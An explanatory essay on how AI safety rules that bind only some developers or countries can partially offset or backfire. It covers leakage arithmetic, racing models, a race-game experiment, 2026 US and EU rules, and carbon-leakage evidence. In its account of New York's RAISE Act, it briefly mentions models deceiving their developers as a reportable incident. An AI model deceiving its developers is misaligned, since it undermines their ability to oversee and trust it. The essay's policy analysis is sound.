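# How Uncoordinated AI Safety Measures Can Increase Risk

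## How a safety measure can raise total risk

AI safety measures are rules, standards and promises meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, a government may require companies to publish how they test their models, a company may promise not to release a model it cannot control, or several companies may agree to outside audits. Most of these measures apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, but hardly any bind every frontier developer in the world. A company's promise binds only that company, and a state's laws reach only developers with some connection to that state.

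An uncoordinated safety measure is a rule or commitment that binds only some of the actors who create a risk. It can work as intended on the developers it binds and still raise total risk because of how other developers respond. Risky work may move to where the rule does not apply. Rivals may rush to win the customers that a cautious company gives up, or build on knowledge that the company published to demonstrate its caution.

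Whether a safety measure raises total risk depends on how large the responses to it are. If they cancel only part of its benefit, total risk still falls, and the result is a partial offset. If they outweigh the benefit, total risk ends up higher than it would have been without the measure, and the result is a backfire. It is easy to mistake a partial offset for a backfire. For example, someone might find that half of a regulated activity moved abroad and conclude that the rule increased total risk. It may have, but it may also have reduced total risk substantially.

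People sometimes call a backfiring measure "negative-sum", a game theory term for games in which the players' gains and losses add up to less than zero. Here the term refers only to total expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. No particular party has to lose for that total to rise. A company that picks up displaced work may earn a good deal from it, and the country that passed the rule may even become safer.

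### The accounting

Suppose that an industry does 100 units of AI development a year and that each unit carries a risk of 1, for a total risk of 100. One country then adopts a safety standard, which lowers the risk of the work done under it to 0.8 per unit. Complying also costs money, which drives out 20 units. Ten of these stop, and the other 10 reappear in places the standard does not cover. The leakage rate is the share of the activity removed by a rule that reappears where the rule does not apply. Here it is 10 out of 20 units, or 50 percent.

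The 80 units that stay now carry a combined risk of 64. If each displaced unit carries a risk of 3, the displaced work adds 30, for a total of 94. This is a severe partial offset, because the standard reduces total risk by 6 instead of the 36 it would have removed if no work had reappeared elsewhere. If each displaced unit carries a risk of 4, the total is 104, which is above the original 100, so the standard has backfired. The same standard leaves a risk of 64 at home in both cases.

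The break-even point is a risk of 3.6 per unit of displaced work. The standard removes 36 units of risk, 16 by making the remaining work safer and 20 by driving work out, so the 10 units of work that reappear must add back more than 36 for total risk to rise. The break-even point falls as the leakage rate rises, from 7.2 if only 5 of the 20 units driven out reappear to 1.8 if all of them do. In each case, total risk rises only if the leakage rate multiplied by the relative danger of the displaced work (its risk per unit compared with the same work before the rule) exceeds 1.8.

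The figure of 1.8 belongs to this example. If a standard drives out a share d of the activity and leaves the rest with a risk of r per unit, it backfires when

leakage rate × relative danger > 1 + (1 − d)(1 − r) / d.

The fraction on the right measures how much the standard reduces the risk from retained work for each unit it drives out. A standard that makes retained work much safer and drives out little can still lower total risk despite a lot of leakage. If a standard drives work out without making the rest safer, the fraction is zero, and the standard raises total risk whenever the product exceeds 1.

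The right-hand side never falls below 1 as long as the standard does no harm at home. So if displaced work is no more dangerous than before, the standard can backfire only when leakage exceeds 100 percent, meaning that it causes more new activity elsewhere than it removed. This can happen if rivals expand in response to one developer's restraint. With a leakage rate of 200 percent and a relative danger of 1, the total is 64 + 40, which is again 104. Otherwise, the standard can backfire only if displaced work becomes substantially more dangerous, perhaps because it moved to developers with weaker security or less outside scrutiny. Displaced work could just as well become less dangerous, if it moves to less capable developers, so the leakage rate alone is not much help in predicting whether a standard will backfire.

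A safety measure can also raise total risk without displacement, through risk compensation. This means taking more risk because something has been made safer, for example by developing faster once a new safeguard is in place. In the example, risk compensation would push the 0.8 back up, and if it rose above 1, the standard would increase risk even where it applies.

Expected harms can be added this way, but probabilities of a single catastrophe cannot, because two independent 50 percent chances combine to 75 percent, not 100. Economists instead add up the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how to convert a hazard into a probability. A hazard of 1 percent a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent. If the 100 units above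 stand for a cumulative hazard of 1, the probability of catastrophe is 63.2 percent without the standard, 60.9 percent in the partial offset and 64.7 percent in the backfire. The differences are smaller than before, but the standard still lowers risk in the partial offset and raises it in the backfire.

### The theory of the second best

Economists described this problem in 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the theory of the second best. An economic model typically has a list of conditions that must all hold for the best outcome, such as prices that reflect full costs and markets free of monopoly. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when one condition can't be met, the best outcome still available may require departing from others. Correcting one distortion while another remains can leave the economy as a whole worse off.

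The usual example is a polluting monopoly. Monopolies keep prices high by producing less, and a factory that produces less also pollutes less, so the two distortions offset each other. If regulators break up the monopoly without limiting the pollution, both output and pollution rise.

In AI safety, the remaining distortion is the work that no rule covers. In the example where displaced work has a risk of 4 per unit, the strict standard leaves a total risk of 104. A mild standard that cuts the risk of retained work only to 0.9, but drives out just 5 units, half of which reappear, leaves 85.5 + 10, or 95.5. If the same standards bound everyone, displaced work could not reappear elsewhere, and the total would be 64 under the strict standard and 85.5 under the mild one. Here the strict standard is better only when it covers everyone, so a regulator who copies the ideal universal rule into a partial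 one may get the worst of the four results.

The theory also points to a remedy, because a second distortion can counteract the first. If the country paid developers enough to keep all 20 units under its strict standard, total risk would be 80 instead of 104. An economist who looked at the subsidy alone would probably call it wasteful.

But the theory is easy to overuse. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that a partial correction can fail, but not that it usually does. Since every real safety measure is partial in some respect, anyone who dislikes a particular rule can cite them against it. Whether a given measure backfires depends on the size of its effects, and the most useful comparison is with having no measure at all. A partial rule may be well worth having even if it achieves far less than a common rule, which limits every competitor equally.

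### Why developers race

How strongly rivals respond to one developer's restraint depends on why they were in a hurry. A race is competition in which arriving earlier brings a reward and safety work takes time or resources. Frontier AI development is a race in this sense, because a company cannot train a stronger model on chips it is using for safety research, and a competitor may release first if the company adds a month of testing.

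Gan distinguishes three reasons for a company to move fast. First, money now is worth more than money later, which would push a company to hurry even if it had no competitors. Second, the company that arrives first may win a commercial lead that latecomers cannot close, so each month of delay reduces a company's chance of winning that lead. Third, a catastrophe would destroy the stakes of every company in the industry, but each company counts only its own stake when it decides how fast to go. If one of three equal companies speeds up, it gets all of the advantage but bears only a third of the danger it adds to the industry. People outside the industry would suffer too, and the companies don't count those losses at all.

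This can happen even if nobody is reckless. The head of each company can sincerely believe that the industry is moving too fast and be willing to sign a rule that slows everyone, yet refuse to slow down alone because he or she expects a rival to take the lead. Gan notes that this objection comes from inside the industry. It is also a prediction about how other people will behave, and it may be wrong, since formal models of races differ on whether rivals speed up, hold steady or slow down when one competitor holds back.

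### The rules in December 2026

Existing safety measures are a patchwork. Most have a coverage threshold, a level of computing power, revenue or spending above which the rule applies. Lawmakers measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual US threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds, and above what threshold | Main duties |
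|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a summary of training data; above the threshold, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
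| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same two thresholds as California | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | Six signatory companies; no threshold | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee |

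The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the widest scope. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Each provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

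California was the first American state to pass a safety law for frontier AI. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's findings, in which the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and warrant further legislation.

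New York followed with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then rewrote at her request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the changes align the law with California's. The amended bill, as published by the New York State Senate, has two tiers. Any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including fine-tuning, must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

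The heavier tier applies only to developers who also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for defining dangerous capabilities, responding when a model has them, and protecting unreleased models from theft. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds, and the state can fine it up to $1 million the first time it breaks its own framework and up to $3 million each later time. These fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face them.

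The New York law is also a partial transparency rule, meaning one that requires disclosure only from some developers, of some facts or to some audiences. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and incident reports go to a state office but do not become public records. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters.

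The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's law but with the addition of independent safety audits. It gives no figure for the Illinois coverage threshold. A company that operates in all three states will face one deadline for incident reports in California, a much shorter one in New York and an outside auditor in Illinois.

The White House Accord is a different kind of measure from all of these. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Its text, much of which is reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to the responsibility of every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but only the signatories made commitments. They promised controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and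 chemical threats, and measures to keep their models from hacking into other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two signatories could pass quite different tests. Gan observes that it also has no penalties. The Accord does not address the speed of development.

None of the five measures limits how fast a developer may go or how much computing power it may use. They mostly require companies to explain themselves, report accidents and let others check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. In terms of the accounting example, such rules mainly affect the risk of the work that stays and should drive little of it away, so large-scale displacement is less likely than it would be under a cap on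 training. But they leave the pressure to race unchanged. The Californian and New York laws also do not cover a company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which gives developers near the threshold some reason to stay below it.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law to unify the state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement among the federal attempts to override state laws since December 2025, but none of these is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame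 and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. That would set a national minimum standard for every developer it covers and leave California, New York and Illinois free to require more.

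## When one developer slows down and its rivals do not

A frontier developer can slow down by training with fewer chips, by testing for longer before a release, or by halting a training run until it has better safeguards. This reduces the danger from its own work, but the effect on total risk depends on how its rivals respond.

Gan's working paper puts numbers on the possible responses in an illustrative scenario. The numbers are not estimates of any company's abilities or of the real risk of catastrophe. The paper is mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to which response.

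### How fast each developer chooses to go

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which aims to produce stronger models. At full speed, each devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. The takeoff then lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan took these two figures, which are judgments rather than measurements, and the number of developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

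Delay reduces danger because safety research continues in the meantime, so developers know more by the time they reach each new level of capability. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also increases danger because people live longer with the dangerous models that already exist. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, which is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if everyone arrives a month later. This value can be negative. If developers learned nothing from safety research, it would be negative at every speed in Gan's example, and even a slowdown that everyone joined would raise total risk.

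The model needs five symbols to describe the choice of speed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of a month: the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay | Depends on speed; 8.3 percent when developers spend half their computing power on capability research |
| N | Number of competing developers | 3 |
| r | Discount rate: how much less money is worth if it arrives a month later | 0.25 percent a month |
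| κ | Contest sensitivity: how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize | 0.075 per month |
| π | The prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain | 0.5 |

With this contest sensitivity, a developer one year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize. If it is a year ahead of two level rivals, its chance of winning is 55 percent, compared with a third if all three were level.

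Now suppose that one developer considers arriving a month later while the others keep their speed. It runs only one of the N projects, so the industry's hazard falls by V/N. In return, the developer loses r by waiting for its money and another κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning. It accepts the delay only if V/N is at least as large as these two losses together. Multiplying everything by N gives the point at which racing developers settle:

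V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In the example this is 3 × 0.25 plus 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25 percent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

Under a common rule, all three developers arrive a month later, so nobody's odds of winning change. Each developer delays by one month but gets the safety benefit of all three slowdowns. The condition becomes V = r, or 0.25 percent a month. A racing developer therefore requires about 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the industry would if it decided jointly.

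In this example, the value of a month rises with speed, so a higher requirement makes the race faster. The common rule that suits the three developers best cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. It's hard to imagine anyone enforcing a near halt for almost six years, so Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. That rule leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

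Gan got the 8.3 percent by assuming that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and then choosing κ to match, so the figure is not evidence of how companies behave. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, since discounting and the shared hazard together account for only 0.75 percent a month. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed speed a stable choice.

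The result also depends on how dangerous development is. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, a racing developer requires 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's figure. The common rule then lowers the probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest for the commercial prize also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule, 44 percent instead of 65. These shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the hazard that each developer ignores.

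Risk also depends on the number of developers. Two racing developers would use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research, with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Four would use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers share it. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

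### One of three holds back

Gan then makes one developer slow down and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Capability research by the developer that holds back | Capability research by each rival | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three held back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

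In the most extreme case, a developer that limits itself so strictly that it almost stops achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every developer. One company almost stopping for years reduces risk less than a rule that delays all three companies by at most a year.

Total risk still falls in every row, so none of these is a backfire. Strictly speaking, none is a partial offset either, because the rivals' response adds to the benefit. If both rivals had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's hazard formula would give a probability of about 61 percent. Their slowdown lowers it to 57 percent. Most of the gap between 57 and 6 percent comes from the large amount of dangerous work the rivals still do, which they would have done anyway.

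A rough calculation from the model's figures shows that one developer's restraint could backfire if its rivals reacted strongly enough. If one developer cut its research from 50 to 25 percent and both rivals raised theirs to the maximum of 95 percent, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 77 percent. If the developer almost stopped instead, the same reaction from its rivals would leave the probability at about 68 percent. Mild restraint is easier to outweigh because it removes less danger. Nothing in Gan's results suggests that rivals would react so strongly.

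The model also shows why a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not last. Once everyone has slowed to 0.06 percent, another month of delay adds only 0.25 percent of safety, far less than the 8.3 percent that a racing developer requires from a month's delay, so each developer would gain by speeding up again.

### When rivals speed up

When a developer drops back, the race among the remaining developers gets closer to even. A small lead then shifts the odds more, which gives them a reason to hurry. But each is also more likely to win, so a further improvement in its odds is worth proportionally less, which gives it a reason to relax.

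Which of these matters more depends on the size of the prize. Let Π be the prize and B the value each of the N developers keeps whether or not it wins, so that π = Π/(Π + NB). For a small amount of restraint, Gan shows that rivals slow down when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up when it is smaller. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the other one always slows down. The threshold is 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five. Rivals are therefore more likely to respond to restraint by speeding up when there are more developers, unless the prize is very large relative to B.

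Gan's main example has three developers and a prize of exactly 3B, the threshold at which rivals don't react to a small act of restraint. The rivals in the table slow down only because the restraint is large. When one of the three developers nearly drops out, the same formulas give a lower threshold, and the other two speed up only if the prize is worth less than B. The finding that rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent therefore depends on the assumed prize, and anyone who assumes a smaller one should expect a different reaction.

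Two other simplifications could change the answer. Each developer picks one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it can't respond to what a rival does. Letting developers change strategy could matter a lot. In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh that Gan cites, high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Gan's model also leaves out income from customers. A developer that cuts research has more computing power to sell, which might help pay for its restraint, although its customers might leave for a stronger AI model.

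### If the cautious developer is also the safest

Gan treats developers as identical, but the usual industry argument for staying in the race is that they differ. If the company that gives up its lead would also have handled the technology most carefully, the loss could affect everyone.

In the model, every developer adds the same danger at a given speed, and all danger ends once the takeoff period is over, so who wins makes no difference to safety. The industry's argument works only if the winner affects safety, perhaps because it controls a very powerful system afterwards or sets the rules for everyone else.

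A rough extension of Gan's numbers gives an estimate of how dangerous a rival's victory would have to be for restraint to backfire. It assumes that the cautious developer would be perfectly safe after winning, and that a victory by either rival would later lead to catastrophe with some fixed probability. Almost stopping cuts the cautious developer's chance of winning from 33 to about 1 percent, but raises the chance of getting through the takeoff period from 25 to 43 percent. On these figures, restraint backfires only if the probability of catastrophe after a rival's victory is above roughly 70 percent.

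That condition is easier to meet if the cautious developer is also safer during the takeoff period. If it contributes only a tenth of the industry's hazard instead of a third, its restraint removes much less danger. A later danger of about 30 percent is then enough for that restraint to backfire, provided the rivals keep their speed. The argument that a careful company should stay in front is therefore strongest for a company that adds very little danger by doing so.

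Any company can argue that it should not slow down because it is the safest, but at most one company can be the safest. A company that wrongly believes it is the safest will refuse to slow down even when doing so would help. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a similar problem between states. In its model, a state may use a risky technology early to stop its rival from using it recklessly. Both states could sincerely reason this way.

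### When safer technology makes developers less careful

A developer can also try to reduce risk by doing more safety research without slowing down. Gan tests what happens when every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. Because the technology is safer, each month of delay adds less safety, so developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, which is all that remains after safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

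This is risk compensation, but it cancels only part of the benefit. In a related test, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability from 75 to 63 percent if nobody changed speed. Developers respond by raising capability research to 61 percent, which brings the probability back up to 66 percent. This cancels about a quarter of the gain, and up to about a third for larger improvements in productivity. More safety research is still clearly worthwhile in the model.

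In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues find conditions under which it isn't. They model two states that compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge grows randomly over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the strongest version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version gives the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. A disaster does 1 unit of harm to each state, and losing does e units of harm to the loser, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two.

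In one example with low enmity (e = 0.3), one state starts ahead of the other. If the strongest version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, neither state uses it at that stage of its knowledge. Between about 17 and 20 percent, they use it only if the state that was behind catches up. Below 17 percent, both always use it. A small safety improvement that lowers the danger from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore raises the overall chance that the race ends in disaster, because each use is only slightly safer and the states now take the risk in situations where they used to hold back.

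Here the safety improvement raises total risk, but this happens only around certain thresholds. Once the technology is safe enough that both states use the strongest version anyway, every further improvement lowers total risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they will use that version even when it is less safe. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between competitors who are only moderately hostile and would otherwise have been cautious. In Gan's model, developers adjust their speed gradually, which may be why their response offsets only part of the safety gain.

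Stafford and colleagues also ask whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state uses the technology only if it catches up, so total risk rises when the gap closes. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on a dangerous version of the technology while it is behind, and total risk falls when it draws level. In the model, the leader cannot slow its own research. But if a leader's restraint mainly helps the other side catch up, the result implies that restraint is more dangerous between moderately hostile rivals than between bitter ones.

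### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, the race would disappear without any limit on speed if all developers published every capability finding immediately. They would then work from a single shared frontier, so no company could get ahead and speed would no longer improve its odds of winning the prize. Because each company's research would move the shared frontier, it would bring forward the danger and the rewards for everyone in the same proportion. The condition for slowing down would become V = r, as under the common rule, and average capability research would fall to the same 0.06 percent.

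This works only in an ideal case. If companies delay publication, they have a head start until they publish, and part of the contest returns. If they keep some research private, they can use it to get ahead. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings even though their own incentives haven't changed. A company that published its findings alone would give up its advantage while its competitors kept theirs.

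### An experiment on falling behind

None of these models shows how people behave when a competitor holds back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

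Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round they chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback for a winner who had chosen Unsafe every time was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for winners who had chosen Unsafe less often.

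The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models when such a race goes wrong. If the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the players are collectively better off being safe when the setback risk is above 33 percent. But players who copy whatever succeeds become safe only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between those figures, a player who is the only one being safe tends to lose to the others, even though all of them would be better off if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues warn that regulation could reduce welfare when the risk is below 33 percent. Welfare here means the players' earnings, so a rule that reduces it may still lower the risk of disaster.

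After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer choices at 90 percent. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. A separate test of each participant's willingness to gamble did not predict these choices.

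The findings about competition came from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a simpler version of the analysis, and about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version for players whose own last move had been Safe. This also means that players were more likely to choose Safe if their opponent had just chosen it, which fits Gan's result that rivals may respond to restraint with some restraint of their own.

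The experiment gives weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, and does not establish it. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each participant's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the reverse, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

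The game also differs from frontier AI development because a setback harmed only the player who caused it, while much of the worry about AI concerns harm to everyone. The researchers did not assign players to cautious or reckless opponents, so they cannot say whether an opponent's moves caused a player's responses. Using language models to simulate companies does not solve these problems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same game and found no common strategy among them. Some models could reproduce the rules but did not keep track of the race.

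### Pledges and pauses

Companies have had to decide whether to make their restraint depend on what others do. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove its pledge to pause. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

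A clause like OpenAI's resembles the behaviour of players in the experiment, who tended to respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves. Rivals have less reason to lower their standards if they know they will lose the advantage when others do the same. But if one company cuts its safeguards anyway, the clause allows the next to follow, and a single lapse can spread through the industry.

Anthropic's decision is unsurprising if the racing condition roughly describes the industry, since keeping a promise to slow down alone goes against each company's own interest. But the decision is not evidence that keeping the promise would have increased risk. In Gan's example, a company that holds back loses nearly all its chance of winning the prize, yet total risk falls by 18 percentage points. People who argue for dropping a pledge often conflate harm to the company with harm to the world.

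We can learn little about either question from the training pauses of 2026. Gan's cautious developer holds back throughout the takeoff period, and its rivals plan accordingly. Rivals have little reason to change their plans for a pause they expect to be short, so they might react to a lasting pause even if none reacted to a brief one. And if a rival released a new model during a pause, we could not conclude that the pause was the reason, because companies usually prepare releases well in advance.

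Slowing down may also put companies at less of a disadvantage than they assume if the rival they fear is not racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should pursue safety both alone and with others. On this view, the bigger danger is that the United States will provoke a race by rushing to win one. The argument depends on judging another country's intentions correctly, which governments have often failed to do.

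### The American renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In 1972, the Soviet Union joined the treaty that banned them and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Stafford and colleagues mention that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

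After the United States renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The order of events alone can't show that American restraint caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, long before Nixon's decision, and Soviet scientists and officers had their own reasons to expand it, including the new possibilities of genetic engineering.

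Soviet leaders could have seen the American halt as an opening only if they believed it was real. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American work continued in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has argued that American disinformation helped sustain that belief. If they are right, the Soviet Union was racing against a programme that no longer existed. It would have had the same motive to race if the American work had continued, and better evidence that it had a rival.

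The comparison with AI is also limited because the United States gave up little. It had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological ones, so it was not forgoing anything like the commercial prize that a developer loses by holding back in Gan's model. The treaty also had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could not easily confirm that the American programme had ended, and the United States could not easily discover that the Soviet one had grown. A rival has little reason to slow down in response to restraint it cannot verify, even when the restraint is real.

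## When one country regulates and others do not

A national law binds every developer in the country, so a careful company no longer loses customers to careless domestic competitors. It may still lose them to companies abroad.

A national law can cause dangerous work to grow abroad in three ways. Developers may move the work there, or their staff may leave for foreign jobs. Foreign companies may take over the business that regulated companies give up. Foreign governments may also regulate less than they would have otherwise, because another country has already acted. Each way needs separate evidence. For example, foreign factories may grow because of a new law even if no factory leaves the country that passed it.

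### Rules about location and rules about sale

How easily a company can escape a national rule depends mostly on what the rule applies to. Some rules apply to work done in a particular place. If a country limited the size of training runs in its data centres, a developer could train its model elsewhere and still sell it in that country. Other rules apply to anything a company sells in a market, wherever it made the product. The EU AI Act mostly works this way, so a company that moves from Paris to Singapore can escape it only by giving up its European customers.

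Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in Britain for training an image generator on its pictures. British copyright law covers copying that takes place in Britain, and Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training had happened there. The EU's AI Act tries to close the same gap in EU copyright law. According to its recitals, anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect that law, wherever the model was trained.

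But rules about sale can miss much of the danger, even if developers cannot escape them by moving to another country. A developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without selling it, and thieves can steal an unreleased model. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

Governments that regulate production within their borders can also regulate the products sold there. The EU has charged its own factories for their carbon emissions since 2005. In January 2026 it began charging for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and several other goods, so a steelmaker that leaves Europe no longer avoids the charge on the steel it sells there.

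### How much work moves

Economists have studied leakage most thoroughly for carbon prices. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a carbon price backfires only if the leakage rate is above 100 percent.

Most estimates are far below that. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) collected 310 of them from 25 studies, mostly simulations of the world economy. Without charges on imports, leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. With them, the mean was 6 percent. *The impact of the unilateral EU commitment on the stability of international climate agreements* also reports negligible leakage from a simulation of the EU's target for 2020. These results depend on what the modellers assume about markets. Mustafa Babiker (2005) simulated energy-intensive industries with a few large companies and large plants that produce more cheaply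 than small ones. Under some of these assumptions, leakage reached 130 percent, so the climate policy of rich countries raised world emissions.

Studies of how companies responded to carbon prices have mostly found little relocation. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence in European manufacturers' trade that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) tracked multinational companies' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that they had shifted emissions out of Europe. But the carbon price was low for most of those years, and the EU gave many factories free allowances to keep them from leaving. The studies show that a mild rule with generous exemptions drove little work away, but their results may not apply to a strict one.

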